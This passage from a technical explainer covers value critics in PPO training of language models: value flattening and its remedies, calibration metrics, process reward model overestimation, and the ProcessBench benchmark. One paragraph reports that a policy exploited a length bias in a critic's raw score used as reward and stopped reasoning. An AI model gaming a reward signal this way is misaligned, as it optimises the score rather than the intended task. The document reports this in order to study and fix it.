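The within-answer share also has limits. It falls when predictions differ more between answers, even if they vary as much within each answer as before. It can rise just because a critic's predictions fluctuate randomly within answers. To tell whether predictions change in the right places, we have to compare them with reference values.

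### When a flat critic harms training

The effect on training depends on λ. Suppose the answer from the start of the section has four steps, with the mistake at step 2. An accurate critic predicts 0.8 before steps 1 and 2, and 0.1 before steps 3 and 4. A flat critic predicts their average, 0.45, throughout. The answer fails, so the advantages are:

| Critic and λ | Step 1 | Step 2 (mistake) | Step 3 | Step 4 |
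|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.70 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Flat, λ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| Accurate, λ = 1 | −0.80 | −0.80 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Flat, λ = 1 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

At λ = 0, the accurate critic puts nearly all the blame on the mistake. The flat critic puts all of it on the last step instead, and collecting more answers like this one wouldn't help.

At λ = 1, the accurate critic gives the sound first step and the mistake the same advantage, because both come before a failure. Their advantages differ when averaged over many continuations. After the first step, 80% of continuations succeed, so its average advantage is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. After the mistake, only 10% succeed, so the average is 0.1 − 0.8 = −0.7. The flat critic raises both averages by 0.35, to +0.35 and −0.35. It also raises the advantage of every alternative to the mistake by 0.35, so the mistake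 remains 0.7 below the policy's average action and the expected policy update stays the same.

At λ = 1, the flat critic makes the advantages noisier. Before the mistake, the mean squared advantage is 0.16 with the accurate critic and about 0.28 with the flat one. After the mistake, it is 0.09 and about 0.21. Li and colleagues note that PPO often makes several updates from the same batch. After the first update, errors in the critic's predictions can affect which changes PPO clips, so the results can differ by more than noise.

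When each action is a single token, a λ close to 1 may not give results similar to λ = 1. If the critic predicts the same value throughout an answer and λ = 0.95, the only nonzero residual is at the end, and its weight 100 tokens earlier is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. A mistake 1,000 tokens from the end therefore receives almost no penalty. Training with λ below 1 requires a critic that tracks changes within the answer, whereas PPO with λ = 1 can learn without one, though less efficiently.

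### Why training favours flat predictions

Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the critic's loss. At λ = 1, this loss is the mean squared difference between the predictions in an answer and its final return R. If v_t is the prediction at position t and v̄ is the average over T positions, the loss for one answer is

$$(R-\bar v)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_1,\dots,v_T).$$

The first term compares the average prediction with the outcome. The second is the variance of the predictions within the answer, so any change in prediction between steps adds to the loss. In the four-step example, the accurate critic has a loss of 0.325, of which 0.1225 is variance. The flat critic has the same average prediction but no variance, so its loss is 0.2025. Training on this failed answer therefore moves the critic's predictions away from the true values.

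Over many answers, the true values still give the lowest expected loss. Suppose the policy makes the mistake one time in five and otherwise reaches a state worth 0.975, which keeps the average at 0.8. After step 2, an accurate critic has an expected squared error of about 0.04, while a critic that keeps predicting 0.8 has an error of 0.16. The variance term pushes a critic toward flat predictions within each answer, but the critic can overcome this by learning which partial answers tend to succeed.

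It is hard for a critic to learn where an answer goes wrong from single outcomes. Zhou and colleagues decompose the expected squared size of the critic's gradient and show that it depends on the squared prediction error plus the variance of the return. When the state value is 0.5, a prediction that is off by 0.2 contributes only 0.04, while the variance contributes 0.25.

Li and colleagues' other explanation is repetition. Neighbouring positions differ by one token, so the critic represents them in nearly the same way, and every position in an answer has the same target. Updates from neighbouring positions therefore point in similar directions, and the measured similarity decreases as positions get further apart. Thousands of updates from one answer may push the predictions for its parts towards the same outcome while teaching the critic little about how those parts differ.

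### Training the critic at fewer positions

Their remedy, sparse proximal policy optimisation (SP³O), computes the critic's loss only 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the answer. For answers of at least 6,144 tokens, it also computes the loss at 95%. The critic still predicts a value at every token, and the policy's update rule stays the same.

Compared with standard PPO, SP³O reduced mean squared error against the Monte Carlo values by 36%, 11% and 21% at the three positions. Li and colleagues subtracted each answer's average from both the predictions and the Monte Carlo values before computing the error, so these figures measure how well the predictions follow changes in value within an answer. AUC and the within-answer share of variance both rose during training.

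The error reductions were measured at the same positions where SP³O trains its critic. For the text between those positions, the only evidence is plots for six prompts, in which the new critic followed the Monte Carlo values more closely. Each critic also scored answers from its own policy, so the states they scored may have differed in difficulty.

The policies trained with SP³O scored higher on average than those trained with PPO or GRPO. The scores below are average accuracies in per cent over seven mathematics benchmarks and six benchmarks of general reasoning:

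| Model and benchmarks | Before training | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, mathematics | 17.95 | 37.60 | 39.26 | 45.57 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, general reasoning | 19.26 | 51.95 | 56.44 | 59.28 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, mathematics | 23.58 | 48.50 | 47.91 | 50.51 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, general reasoning | 38.21 | 64.38 | 64.91 | 66.37 |

The gains are much smaller for the larger model, and on one of its mathematics benchmarks, Minerva, SP³O scored below both PPO and GRPO.

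Further experiments with the 4B model support sparse training but don't make clear why it works. Policies learned best with three to eight positions per answer. With 16, the result was close to standard PPO's, even though 16 positions in an 8,000-token answer would still be about 500 tokens apart. Three randomly placed positions gave 36.59% accuracy, below standard PPO's 37.60%, while fixed positions at 20%, 50% and 80% of the answer gave 44.65%.

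Where the positions fall also seems to matter. Three random positions are usually far apart in a long answer, so random placement should have captured much of the benefit if it came only from using fewer and less similar positions. Removing the extra position near the end lowered accuracy from 45.57% to 44.10% and raised the rate of repetitive text from 1.12% to 18.33%, so covering the end of long answers may explain part of the benefit.

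### Is one prediction per pass too limited?

A standard critic reads the partial answer and outputs a number in a single pass through the network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, argue that this design limits which value functions a critic can represent, because a network of fixed depth can perform only a limited number of sequential steps. Earlier theoretical work constructed decision processes whose values such a network cannot represent if a widely held assumption in complexity theory is true. A model can perform more sequential steps by writing out intermediate reasoning.

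In one experiment, researchers froze Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success, repeating each setup with ten random seeds. The standard critics' errors were similar at every size and varied sharply between seeds. Generative critics, which write a short chain of reasoning and give a score from 0 to 10, had lower errors at every size, improved with size, and varied less between seeds.

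At 8 billion parameters, the standard critic had a mean squared error of 0.0666 and the generative critic had 0.0531. Each reference value came from only 16 continuations, so sampling noise could account for up to 0.016 of each error. On average, this noise does not affect the difference between the two errors.

The researchers also tested whether each critic could pick the best of several next segments of an answer:

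| Candidates | Random choice | Standard critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

Each reference value here came from 32 continuations, so it is noisy. With eight candidates, the wrong one will sometimes have the highest reference value by chance, so even a perfect critic would score below 100%.

Besides its reasoning, the generative critic benefits from instructions that state the policy's size and average success rate, and from initial training on reasoning examples written by GPT-5. Neither explains the whole improvement. Removing the information about the policy raised the error from 0.051 to 0.058, and skipping the GPT-5 examples raised it to 0.056. Knowing the particular policy still matters a great deal, since GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 when prompted to make the same predictions, even with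 the information about the policy.

These results suggest that limited expressiveness is plausibly part of the problem. The theory shows that some value functions are too hard to compute in a single pass, but it doesn't show that this is true of the values of ordinary mathematical answers. Shan and colleagues also acknowledge that the theory allows the amount of reasoning to grow with the problem, while a practical critic has a fixed limit. SP³O reduced errors within answers with a critic that still predicts in one pass, so some of the flattening must come from training.

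In a full training run, the policy with a generative critic reached an average accuracy of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks. Three runs with a pretrained standard critic averaged 50.9%, and the best reached 51.2%. The generative critic's lead was small and came from a single run, and its training used about 2.1 times as much computation per iteration as PPO.

Wang and colleagues kept the single pass and changed what the critic outputs. Their method, tracking-value PPO (TPPO), has the critic predict how much each token changes the log-odds of success, the logarithm of V / (1 − V). It adds these changes up along the answer and converts the total back into a probability. By Bayes' rule, the true change for a token a_t is

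$$\log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)},$$

which compares how often the policy writes that token in successful and failed continuations. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 means that the odds of success fall from 4 to 1/9, so the bad step is 36 times as common among failures as among successes.

The critic still learns only from final outcomes, so it is not guaranteed to recover the correct change at each token. With a fixed policy and the same loss function, the new design raised agreement on the direction of changes from 51.1% to 53.9%, excluding changes smaller than one standard error, so the critic still had the direction wrong in about 46% of cases. Yet policies trained with TPPO scored higher than those trained with PPO on average across seven mathematics benchmarks, by 7.0 percentage points for the 4B base model and 8.4 for the 8B model.

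## Are a critic's or verifier's scores usable as probabilities?

If a critic gives 1,000 partial answers a score of 0.7, and its scores are probabilities of success, about 700 of those answers should end correctly. A critic is calibrated if this match holds at every score. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) defines the condition for a model's confidence. For a critic with prediction V̂, it becomes

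$$\Pr(R = 1 \mid \hat V = v) = v.$$

Reranking uses only the order of the scores, but calibration matters when a program uses the number itself, for example to abandon an answer with less than a 10% chance of success or to decide how many more answers to sample.

### Calibration and discrimination

A reliability diagram sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and plots each bin's success rate against its average prediction. A calibrated critic's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the critic is overconfident. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of predictions n_b in each bin:

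$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar V_b - \bar R_b\bigr|$$

V̄_b is the bin's average prediction and R̄_b is its success rate. For scale, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found ECEs above 0.3 for language models' stated confidence in their answers to competition problems, mostly because of overconfidence.

ECE depends on the bins. If half the predictions in a bin are 0.1 too high and half are 0.1 too low, the errors can cancel. Small bins raise ECE through sampling noise. With 50 answers in a bin and a true success rate of 0.5, even a perfectly calibrated critic has an average gap of about 0.06 between its predictions and the observed success rate. As with EV, counting tokens instead of answers makes the sample look larger than it is.

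ECE also says nothing about discrimination. Take the earlier batch again, in which half the prompts have a success rate of 90% and half have 10%:

| Prediction for easy and hard prompts | ECE | AUC | Brier score | EV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| 0.45 and 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.48 |

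The first critic always predicts the average success rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but can't tell answers apart. The last critic predicts half the correct probability for every answer. This ruins its calibration but leaves its AUC unchanged, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

Calibration doesn't rule out value flattening. If 90% of the answers to an easy prompt succeed, a critic that predicts 0.9 throughout every answer is calibrated at every position, even though its score never drops after a mistake.

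### The Brier score and explained variance

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, depends on both calibration and discrimination. If the true chance of success is p, a prediction of v has an expected score of (v − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest at v = p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the Brier score in its training reward so that a language model's expected reward is higher when its stated confidence matches its chance of being correct.

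Let c(v) be the success rate among answers with score v, and R̄ the overall success rate. The Brier score then splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\hat V - c(\hat V))^2\bigr] - \operatorname{Var}\bigl(c(\hat V)\bigr) + \bar R(1-\bar R)$$

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called resolution, measures how much the success rate differs between scores. The third depends only on the tasks and the policy. For the critic that halves every probability, the terms give 0.1025 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.1925.

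The link with explained variance follows from the fact that a mean square equals a variance plus a squared mean. If b is the average prediction minus the overall success rate, the Brier score is Var(R − V̂) + b². The Brier skill score compares this with the score of a critic that always predicts R̄, which is Var(R):

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}, \qquad \text{EV} = \text{BSS} + \frac{b^2}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

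The critic that predicts 0.8 and 0 has a skill score of 0.60. Its predictions are 0.1 too low on average. EV excludes this average error, so it is higher than the skill score by 0.1² / 0.25 = 0.04, which makes it 0.64, the same as for the accurate critic. The critic that halves every probability has a lower EV. Its average error of 0.25 doesn't affect EV, but its predictions are too low by 0.45 on easy prompts and by 0.05 on hard ones, and that difference reduces EV.

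A PPO critic trained by squared error on final outcomes minimises a Brier score, but better calibration wouldn't make it a step-level verifier. In examples from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the critic's value didn't fall at the step containing the error that later led to a contradiction.

### When a constant offset matters in PPO

Suppose every prediction is too high by c and γ is 1. The one-step residual is r_t + V̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t). Before the last token, c appears in both predictions and cancels. At the last token, T, there is no next prediction, so the residual is lower by c. GAE passes this change back with a weight of λ per token:

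$$\Delta \hat A_t = -c\,\lambda^{T-t}$$

At λ = 1, adding a constant c to all of a critic's values lowers every advantage by c. PPO code commonly normalises advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and subtracting the mean removes this offset. Without normalisation, the offset would at worst add noise.

At λ = 0.95, the change is concentrated at the end of the answer. With c = 0.2, the advantage falls by 0.2 at the last token, by 0.12 ten tokens earlier, and by 0.001 100 tokens before the last. In a batch of 1,000-token answers, the average change is 0.004, so normalisation corrects almost none of the error at the end.

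This affects answer length. If the policy ends its answer now, the offset lowers the advantage of ending by 0.2. If it writes another 100 tokens first, the offset lowers the advantage of continuing by only 0.001. Overestimating success therefore pushes the policy towards longer answers, and underestimating it towards shorter ones. Underestimation could easily arise in training, because a critic that lags behind an improving policy predicts too low.

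If the offset varies between tokens in an answer, normalisation can't remove it, even at λ = 1. At that setting, an offset of c_t at token t changes that token's advantage by −c_t, so tokens where the critic's prediction is too low look better than they are.

### Value-Calibrated PPO

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found a biased critic when they trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. They had initialised the critic from a reward model, as is common. The reward model had learnt to score only finished answers, and it gave lower scores to earlier tokens because the answer was less complete at that point. The critic's predictions therefore rose along the answer whether or not the reasoning improved. The resulting advantages were too high, especially for early tokens. The policy's answers became much shorter and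 its accuracy fell.

One of the two changes in Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO) is value pretraining, which keeps the policy fixed and trains the critic on actual returns before reinforcement learning starts. With a pretrained critic, the collapse in answer length disappeared. The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the fast stage as the critic learning the right range of values, and the slow stage as it learning which tokens help.

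VC-PPO's other change is to use separate values of λ for the critic and the policy. It trains the critic with λ = 1, so that the final reward counts fully in the targets for early tokens, and keeps a lower λ for the policy, which reduces noise.

With answers limited to 8,000 tokens of context, the accuracies on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) were:

| Method | AIME accuracy (%) |
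|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ | 29.4 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 |

With a 16,000-token context, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO reached 38.9%. The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares PPO at the shorter context limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. With both methods at the shorter limit, the score still rose from 5.6% to 41.9%.

How much each change contributed is less clear. With the critic's λ fixed at 1, accuracy was 34.3%, 41.3%, 41.9% and 29.4% for policy λ values of 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 1. The last figure matches the run without separate λ values, which suggests that run used λ = 1 for both models. If so, the comparison supports a lower λ for the policy but doesn't test a higher λ for the critic. It also lacks a run that omits only pretraining. The amount of pretraining did matter, since accuracy after 100 steps of reinforcement learning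 was 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1% with 50, 100 and 150 pretraining steps.

Yuan and colleagues don't use "calibrated" in its statistical sense in VC-PPO. They checked the critic's loss and how its advantages varied with position, but reported no reliability diagram, ECE or Brier score. Pretraining on actual returns probably did improve calibration, since it minimises squared error. Their rewards were +1 and −1, so a prediction of v corresponds to a success probability of (v + 1)/2. *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) also uses the word loosely. It averages the predictions of two small critics, each trained on half the answers to every prompt, and compares designs mainly by the policy's test accuracy.

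### Do process reward models overestimate success?

Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, tested PRM scores as success probabilities for six policies. They sampled eight answers per problem, continued each partial answer eight times, and compared the PRM's score with the share of continuations that succeeded. The main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, from Zhang and colleagues. The problems came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems similar to the PRM's training data, and from the harder AIME papers of 2024 and 2025. The table gives each policy's accuracy with a single answer, and the PRM's ECE before and after recalibration:

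| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | ECE before | ECE after | AIME accuracy | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 70% | 0.16 | 0.14 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 80% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.08 |
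| R1-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.07 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Scores above the measured success rate accounted for 71% to 92% of the squared error on MATH500 and over 96% on AIME. Park and colleagues say overestimation is worse for weaker policies, which is broadly true on MATH500. On AIME, however, the most accurate policy had the largest ECE and the least accurate had the smallest. One possible reason is that the stronger policies' failed solutions look more convincing step by step.

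PRM training can be expected to cause some overestimation. A high score can correctly indicate that the reasoning so far is sound but be far too high as a probability of success, as with the correct running total in the sum from 1 to 40. Hard Monte Carlo labels also raise scores because they mark a state as correct if any sampled continuation succeeds. With eight continuations, a PRM that fits these labels perfectly would score a state with a value of 0.2 at 0.83. The ECEs show that the scores aren't success probabilities for these policies, but they don't show that the PRM is bad at finding errors.

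### What recalibration achieves

Standard recalibration methods learn one function that converts old scores into new ones. Temperature scaling divides the model's logits (its scores before conversion to probabilities) by a constant. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never decreases, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of its bin. Park and colleagues found that these methods often helped with weak policies on MATH500 but typically failed on AIME.

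Recalibrating scores with a single function gives every partial answer with the same score the same new probability, even if a score of 0.8 means likely success on an easy problem and near-certain failure on a hard one. Temperature scaling also cannot lower a score of 0.9 below 0.5 when the score is computed from two logits, even though the success rate on AIME is much lower than 0.5.

Park and colleagues instead fine-tuned part of the PRM on measured success rates from 500 other problems, so the new model can use the text as well as the old score. It predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success probability. ECE fell in all twelve comparisons, though only slightly for Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500.

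Average calibration error, which gives each bin equal weight, got worse after recalibration for two of the policies on MATH500. However, its values before recalibration match ECE to four decimal places for all six policies there. This would be unlikely with bins of different sizes, so those figures may contain a mistake.

A PRM's ECE can fall without the PRM getting better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Llama-3.2-1B almost never succeeds on AIME, so a PRM that always predicted a number close to zero would also have a very low ECE there. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a similar case with an agent that learnt to state its confidence at each step. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163, while only 5.7% of steps succeeded, so much of the improvement in ECE and Brier score came from learning the average success rate.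 Success among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence also rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%, which shows that discrimination improved too.

Park and colleagues also tested the recalibrated scores in use. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, the number of answers needed for a probability C of at least one success is

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)} \right\rceil.$$

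For C = 0.99, this gives 7 answers at p = 0.5 and 44 at p = 0.1. They used the PRM's score for the problem alone as p and capped the number of answers at 64. On MATH500, the original PRM's scores gave every policy an average of 1.04 answers, although the policies' accuracies ranged from 23% to 80%. The scores were the same for every policy because the PRM's input contained no text from the policy.

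With the original scores, Llama-3.2-1B therefore stayed at about 23% accuracy. With the recalibrated scores, it reached 46% using 64% of the 64-answer maximum, close to the 48% it reached with all 64 answers. But the recalibrated version also used the model's 10th percentile as p, which made the method more cautious, and some of the benefit could come from that caution alone.

### Calibration for another policy

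Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error that appears when a PRM learns from one policy's continuations and then scores another's. If π₁ supplied the training labels and π₂ continues the answers now, the error of a score r at state s is

$$r(s) - V^{\pi_2}(s) = \bigl[r(s) - V^{\pi_1}(s)\bigr] + \bigl[V^{\pi_1}(s) - V^{\pi_2}(s)\bigr].$$

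The first bracket is the PRM's error for π₁, the policy it learnt from. The second is the difference between the two policies' success rates, which remains even if the PRM is perfect for π₁. If π₁ would succeed 80% of the time from a state and the second policy 30%, a score that is correct for π₁ is 0.5 too high for the second policy.

The tests of both parts used mathematics problems with images. When the labelling policy stayed the same, the PRM's errors centred on zero on a familiar kind of problem but were much larger on a geometry set held out of training. When a weaker 2-billion-parameter model wrote the continuations, the scores were too high on average, even on a familiar kind of problem. The overestimate was larger on an unfamiliar set, though the PRM's own errors could have contributed to it.

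This correction combines several PRMs and gives more weight to those with lower scores. It suits a policy weaker than the one that supplied the labels. The PRM would tend to underestimate a stronger policy's chances, so lowering the scores would increase the error.

Recalibration also reduces calibration error more for some policies than for others. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) used a language model to predict when agents would fail. Recalibration cut its ECE by 44% for agents based on Qwen-3-8B and by 58% for those based on GLM-4.7. It made almost no difference for those based on MiniMax-M2.1, because the predictions for them were already close to calibrated.

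### Critics during and after training

During PPO, a critic can become miscalibrated as the policy changes. Its calibration also depends on its starting point. In *Knowing When to Ask*, a critic with a warm-up had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.043, compared with 0.238 for one without.

*Start Classifying* (2026) presents HL-Gauss PPO, whose critic predicts a distribution over possible scores. It compared critics on the same partial answers, so the results don't reflect differences in the text being scored. The HL-Gauss critic had a better Brier score and ECE than a standard critic trained by squared error, which was overconfident on partial answers likely to fail. The paper suggests that such overconfidence weakens learning from rare successes. If the true value is 0.1 and the critic predicts 0.3, a success at λ = 1 gets an advantage of 0.7 instead of 0.9. But a failure gets −0.3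 instead of −0.1, and the two changes cancel in the expected update before normalisation and clipping, so the overconfidence is more certain to add noise than to weaken this learning.

A standard critic's output isn't restricted to the range from 0 to 1, whereas TPPO's critic always outputs a probability. Wang and colleagues computed advantages at λ = 1 with each critic and compared their signs with those based on Monte Carlo values. At the last four checkpoints, TPPO's signs were right 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's, a much larger gain than it made in getting the direction of value changes right. PPO's unrestricted output may explain part of the gain in sign accuracy, because the sign of R − V̂ can only be wrong if V̂ falls outside the range from 0 to 1, unless the advantages are centred first.

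In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026; not the group that studied value flattening) measured how a critic's scores shift over a training run. They used nine checkpoints of one critic to score finished answers from ten stages of the policy. AUC rose from 0.913 to 0.965, and AUC among answers to the same problem rose from 0.765 to 0.842. But the cut-off with the best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect answers) ranged from 0.462 to 1.082. If the scores were calibrated, that cut-off would equal the overall success rate, so it would be the same for every checkpoint that scored the same answers.

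A critic's errors are more serious when its scores are used as the reward for further training than when they are only a baseline. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a reward model for software agents, shows that the gap between a score and the actual success rate multiplies directly into the policy gradient when the score is the reward. Subtracting a baseline can remove a constant gap, but not one that varies between answers.

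Li and colleagues found that, among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score. They call this a bias, but a calibrated critic could show the same pattern if longer answers fail more often. Length would then be evidence of failure, and using it would lower the scores of long correct answers too.

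The pattern becomes a problem once the policy can exploit it: when they used the raw score as the reward, the policy stopped reasoning. To fix this, they fitted a length correction and a cut-off on 512 answers, then gave the policy a reward of 1 for corrected scores above the cut-off and 0 for those below it. These rewards agreed with the automatic check on 93.4% of the same 512 answers, but the policy had produced those answers before the further training began.

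## How does ProcessBench test whether a verifier finds the first wrong step?

A critic can accurately predict the chance of success without showing which step is wrong. To test whether a verifier finds mistakes, researchers need solutions in which people have already located them. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 such solutions to mathematics problems. Before then, researchers usually evaluated PRMs by best-of-N accuracy, which depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions.

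### The task

The verifier receives a problem and a solution split into steps, numbered from 0. It has to give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct.

The task stops at the first error because later steps are hard to label. If one step concludes that x = 2 when x is 3, the next steps may use valid algebra on the wrong value. Experts could disagree about whether those steps are correct, because they follow from what came before but their results are false.

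A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept, or if it leaves out a condition or justification that the solution needs to be valid. The chance of still reaching the right answer doesn't matter, so the wrong count of pairs in the sum from 1 to 40 would be the first error.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the task with a problem that asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small language model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote this solution:

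| Step | Claim | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Yes |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Yes |
| 2 | cos θ = cos(180° − θ), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | No |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | Not labelled |

The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The solution's steps lead to n = 28, but the correct answer is 152, because cos 208° = cos(360° − 208°) = cos 152°. The first wrong step is therefore step 2, so the label is 2 and a verifier that answers 3 gets no credit. Step 3 is a true statement about cosine when read alone, so it would be hard to say whether it is an error.

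QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, found the mistake by testing the false identity at θ = 30°, where the two sides have opposite signs. The score depends only on the step number, so a verifier that gives the right number for a bad reason also gets full credit.

### How the solutions got their labels

The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Twelve Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Some models put a line break after every short remark and others wrote long paragraphs. Zheng and colleagues therefore removed the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones between logically complete steps. This altered the text in under 0.5% of cases, and they dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

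Zheng and colleagues then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers and had three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics label each one. The experts also received reference solutions, because they hesitated over olympiad problems when they weren't sure of the right approach. If the first three experts disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth labelled the solution until three labels matched. Zheng and colleagues discarded solutions on which no three of the five experts agreed, about 30% in total.

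| Subset | Solutions with an error | Correct solutions | Right final answers with an error | Erroneous solutions on which the first three experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 207 | 193 | 3.5% | 66.7% |
| MATH | 594 | 406 | 18.8% | 59.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 661 | 339 | 32.2% | 52.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 759 | 241 | 51.8% | 47.8% |

More than half of the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench with a right final answer contain an error. This figure describes the solutions selected for the benchmark, not the usual output of any one model. But the error rate rose with difficulty for every model that Zheng and colleagues compared, so the pattern doesn't come from a few weak models.

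On the Omni-MATH problems, checking only the final answer would accept 259 flawed solutions along with the 241 correct ones. This matters for any method that uses final answers to learn whether reasoning is sound, including Monte Carlo labelling.

### The score

For each subset, the score combines two accuracies. Let a_err be the share of erroneous solutions for which the verifier names the exact step, and a_cor the share of correct solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean:

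$$\text{F1} = \frac{2\,a_{\text{err}}\,a_{\text{cor}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{cor}}}$$

The name F1 is confusing here because it usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are errors) and recall (the share of errors flagged). The usual F1 depends on how common errors are. If a verifier reported an error in every Omni-MATH solution, its precision at detecting which solutions contain errors would be 76% and its recall 100%, giving a usual F1 of 86%. Its ProcessBench F1 would be 0, because it never accepts a correct solution.

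Zheng and colleagues trained their own PRM by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on the human labels of PRM800K. On GSM8K, it located 53.1% of the errors and accepted 95.3% of the correct solutions:

$$\frac{2 \times 53.1 \times 95.3}{53.1 + 95.3} = 68.2$$

The ordinary average would be 74.2. The difference grows when the accuracies are further apart. A verifier with accuracies of 4.0% and 95.0% would score 7.7, although their average is 49.5.

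Some real models are about this lopsided. On MATH, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 98.3% of correct solutions but located only 3.4% of errors, for a score of 6.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite problem. It located 41.9% of errors but accepted only 2.7% of correct solutions, for a score of 5.1. The score alone can't distinguish a verifier that misses errors from one that flags errors in correct solutions.

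A guess based only on a step's position finds the first error in 19% of erroneous GSM8K solutions and 23% of erroneous Omni-MATH solutions, according to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026). A guesser that reported an error in 70% of GSM8K solutions at random could therefore score about 19 on GSM8K. Four of the language models in the original tests scored lower. Two small judges were given only solutions that contained an error and were asked only where the first one was. They found it in 32% to 52% of cases, well above the guessing rate.

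ProcessBench's overall score is the unweighted average of its four subset scores. GSM8K has 400 solutions and the other subsets have 1,000 each, so a solution to an easy GSM8K problem counts about two and a half times as much as a solution to an olympiad problem.

### Turning step scores into a verdict

A prompted judge can name the first wrong step directly. Many PRMs instead output a score for each step, so the researcher needs a cut-off. The first step that scores below the cut-off is the predicted error, and if no step does, the prediction is −1.

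Suppose a PRM gives the four steps of the cosine solution scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.62 and 0.40. A cut-off of 0.7 gives the right answer, step 2. A cut-off of 0.92 gives step 1, 0.5 gives step 3, and 0.3 gives no error. Raising the cut-off can only reduce the number of correct solutions that the PRM accepts. On erroneous solutions, accuracy usually rises with the cut-off at first, then falls as the PRM starts to reject sound steps before the mistake.

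Zheng and colleagues used the cut-off that scored best on GSM8K for all four subsets. To test the effect of this choice, they also picked the best cut-off for each subset. Skywork-PRM-7B's score on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1, mostly because the PRM accepted more correct solutions. Its average over the four subsets rose only from 42.1 to about 44. The cut-off chosen on GSM8K's easier problems was too strict for hard ones, but this explains little of the PRM's weakness on them.

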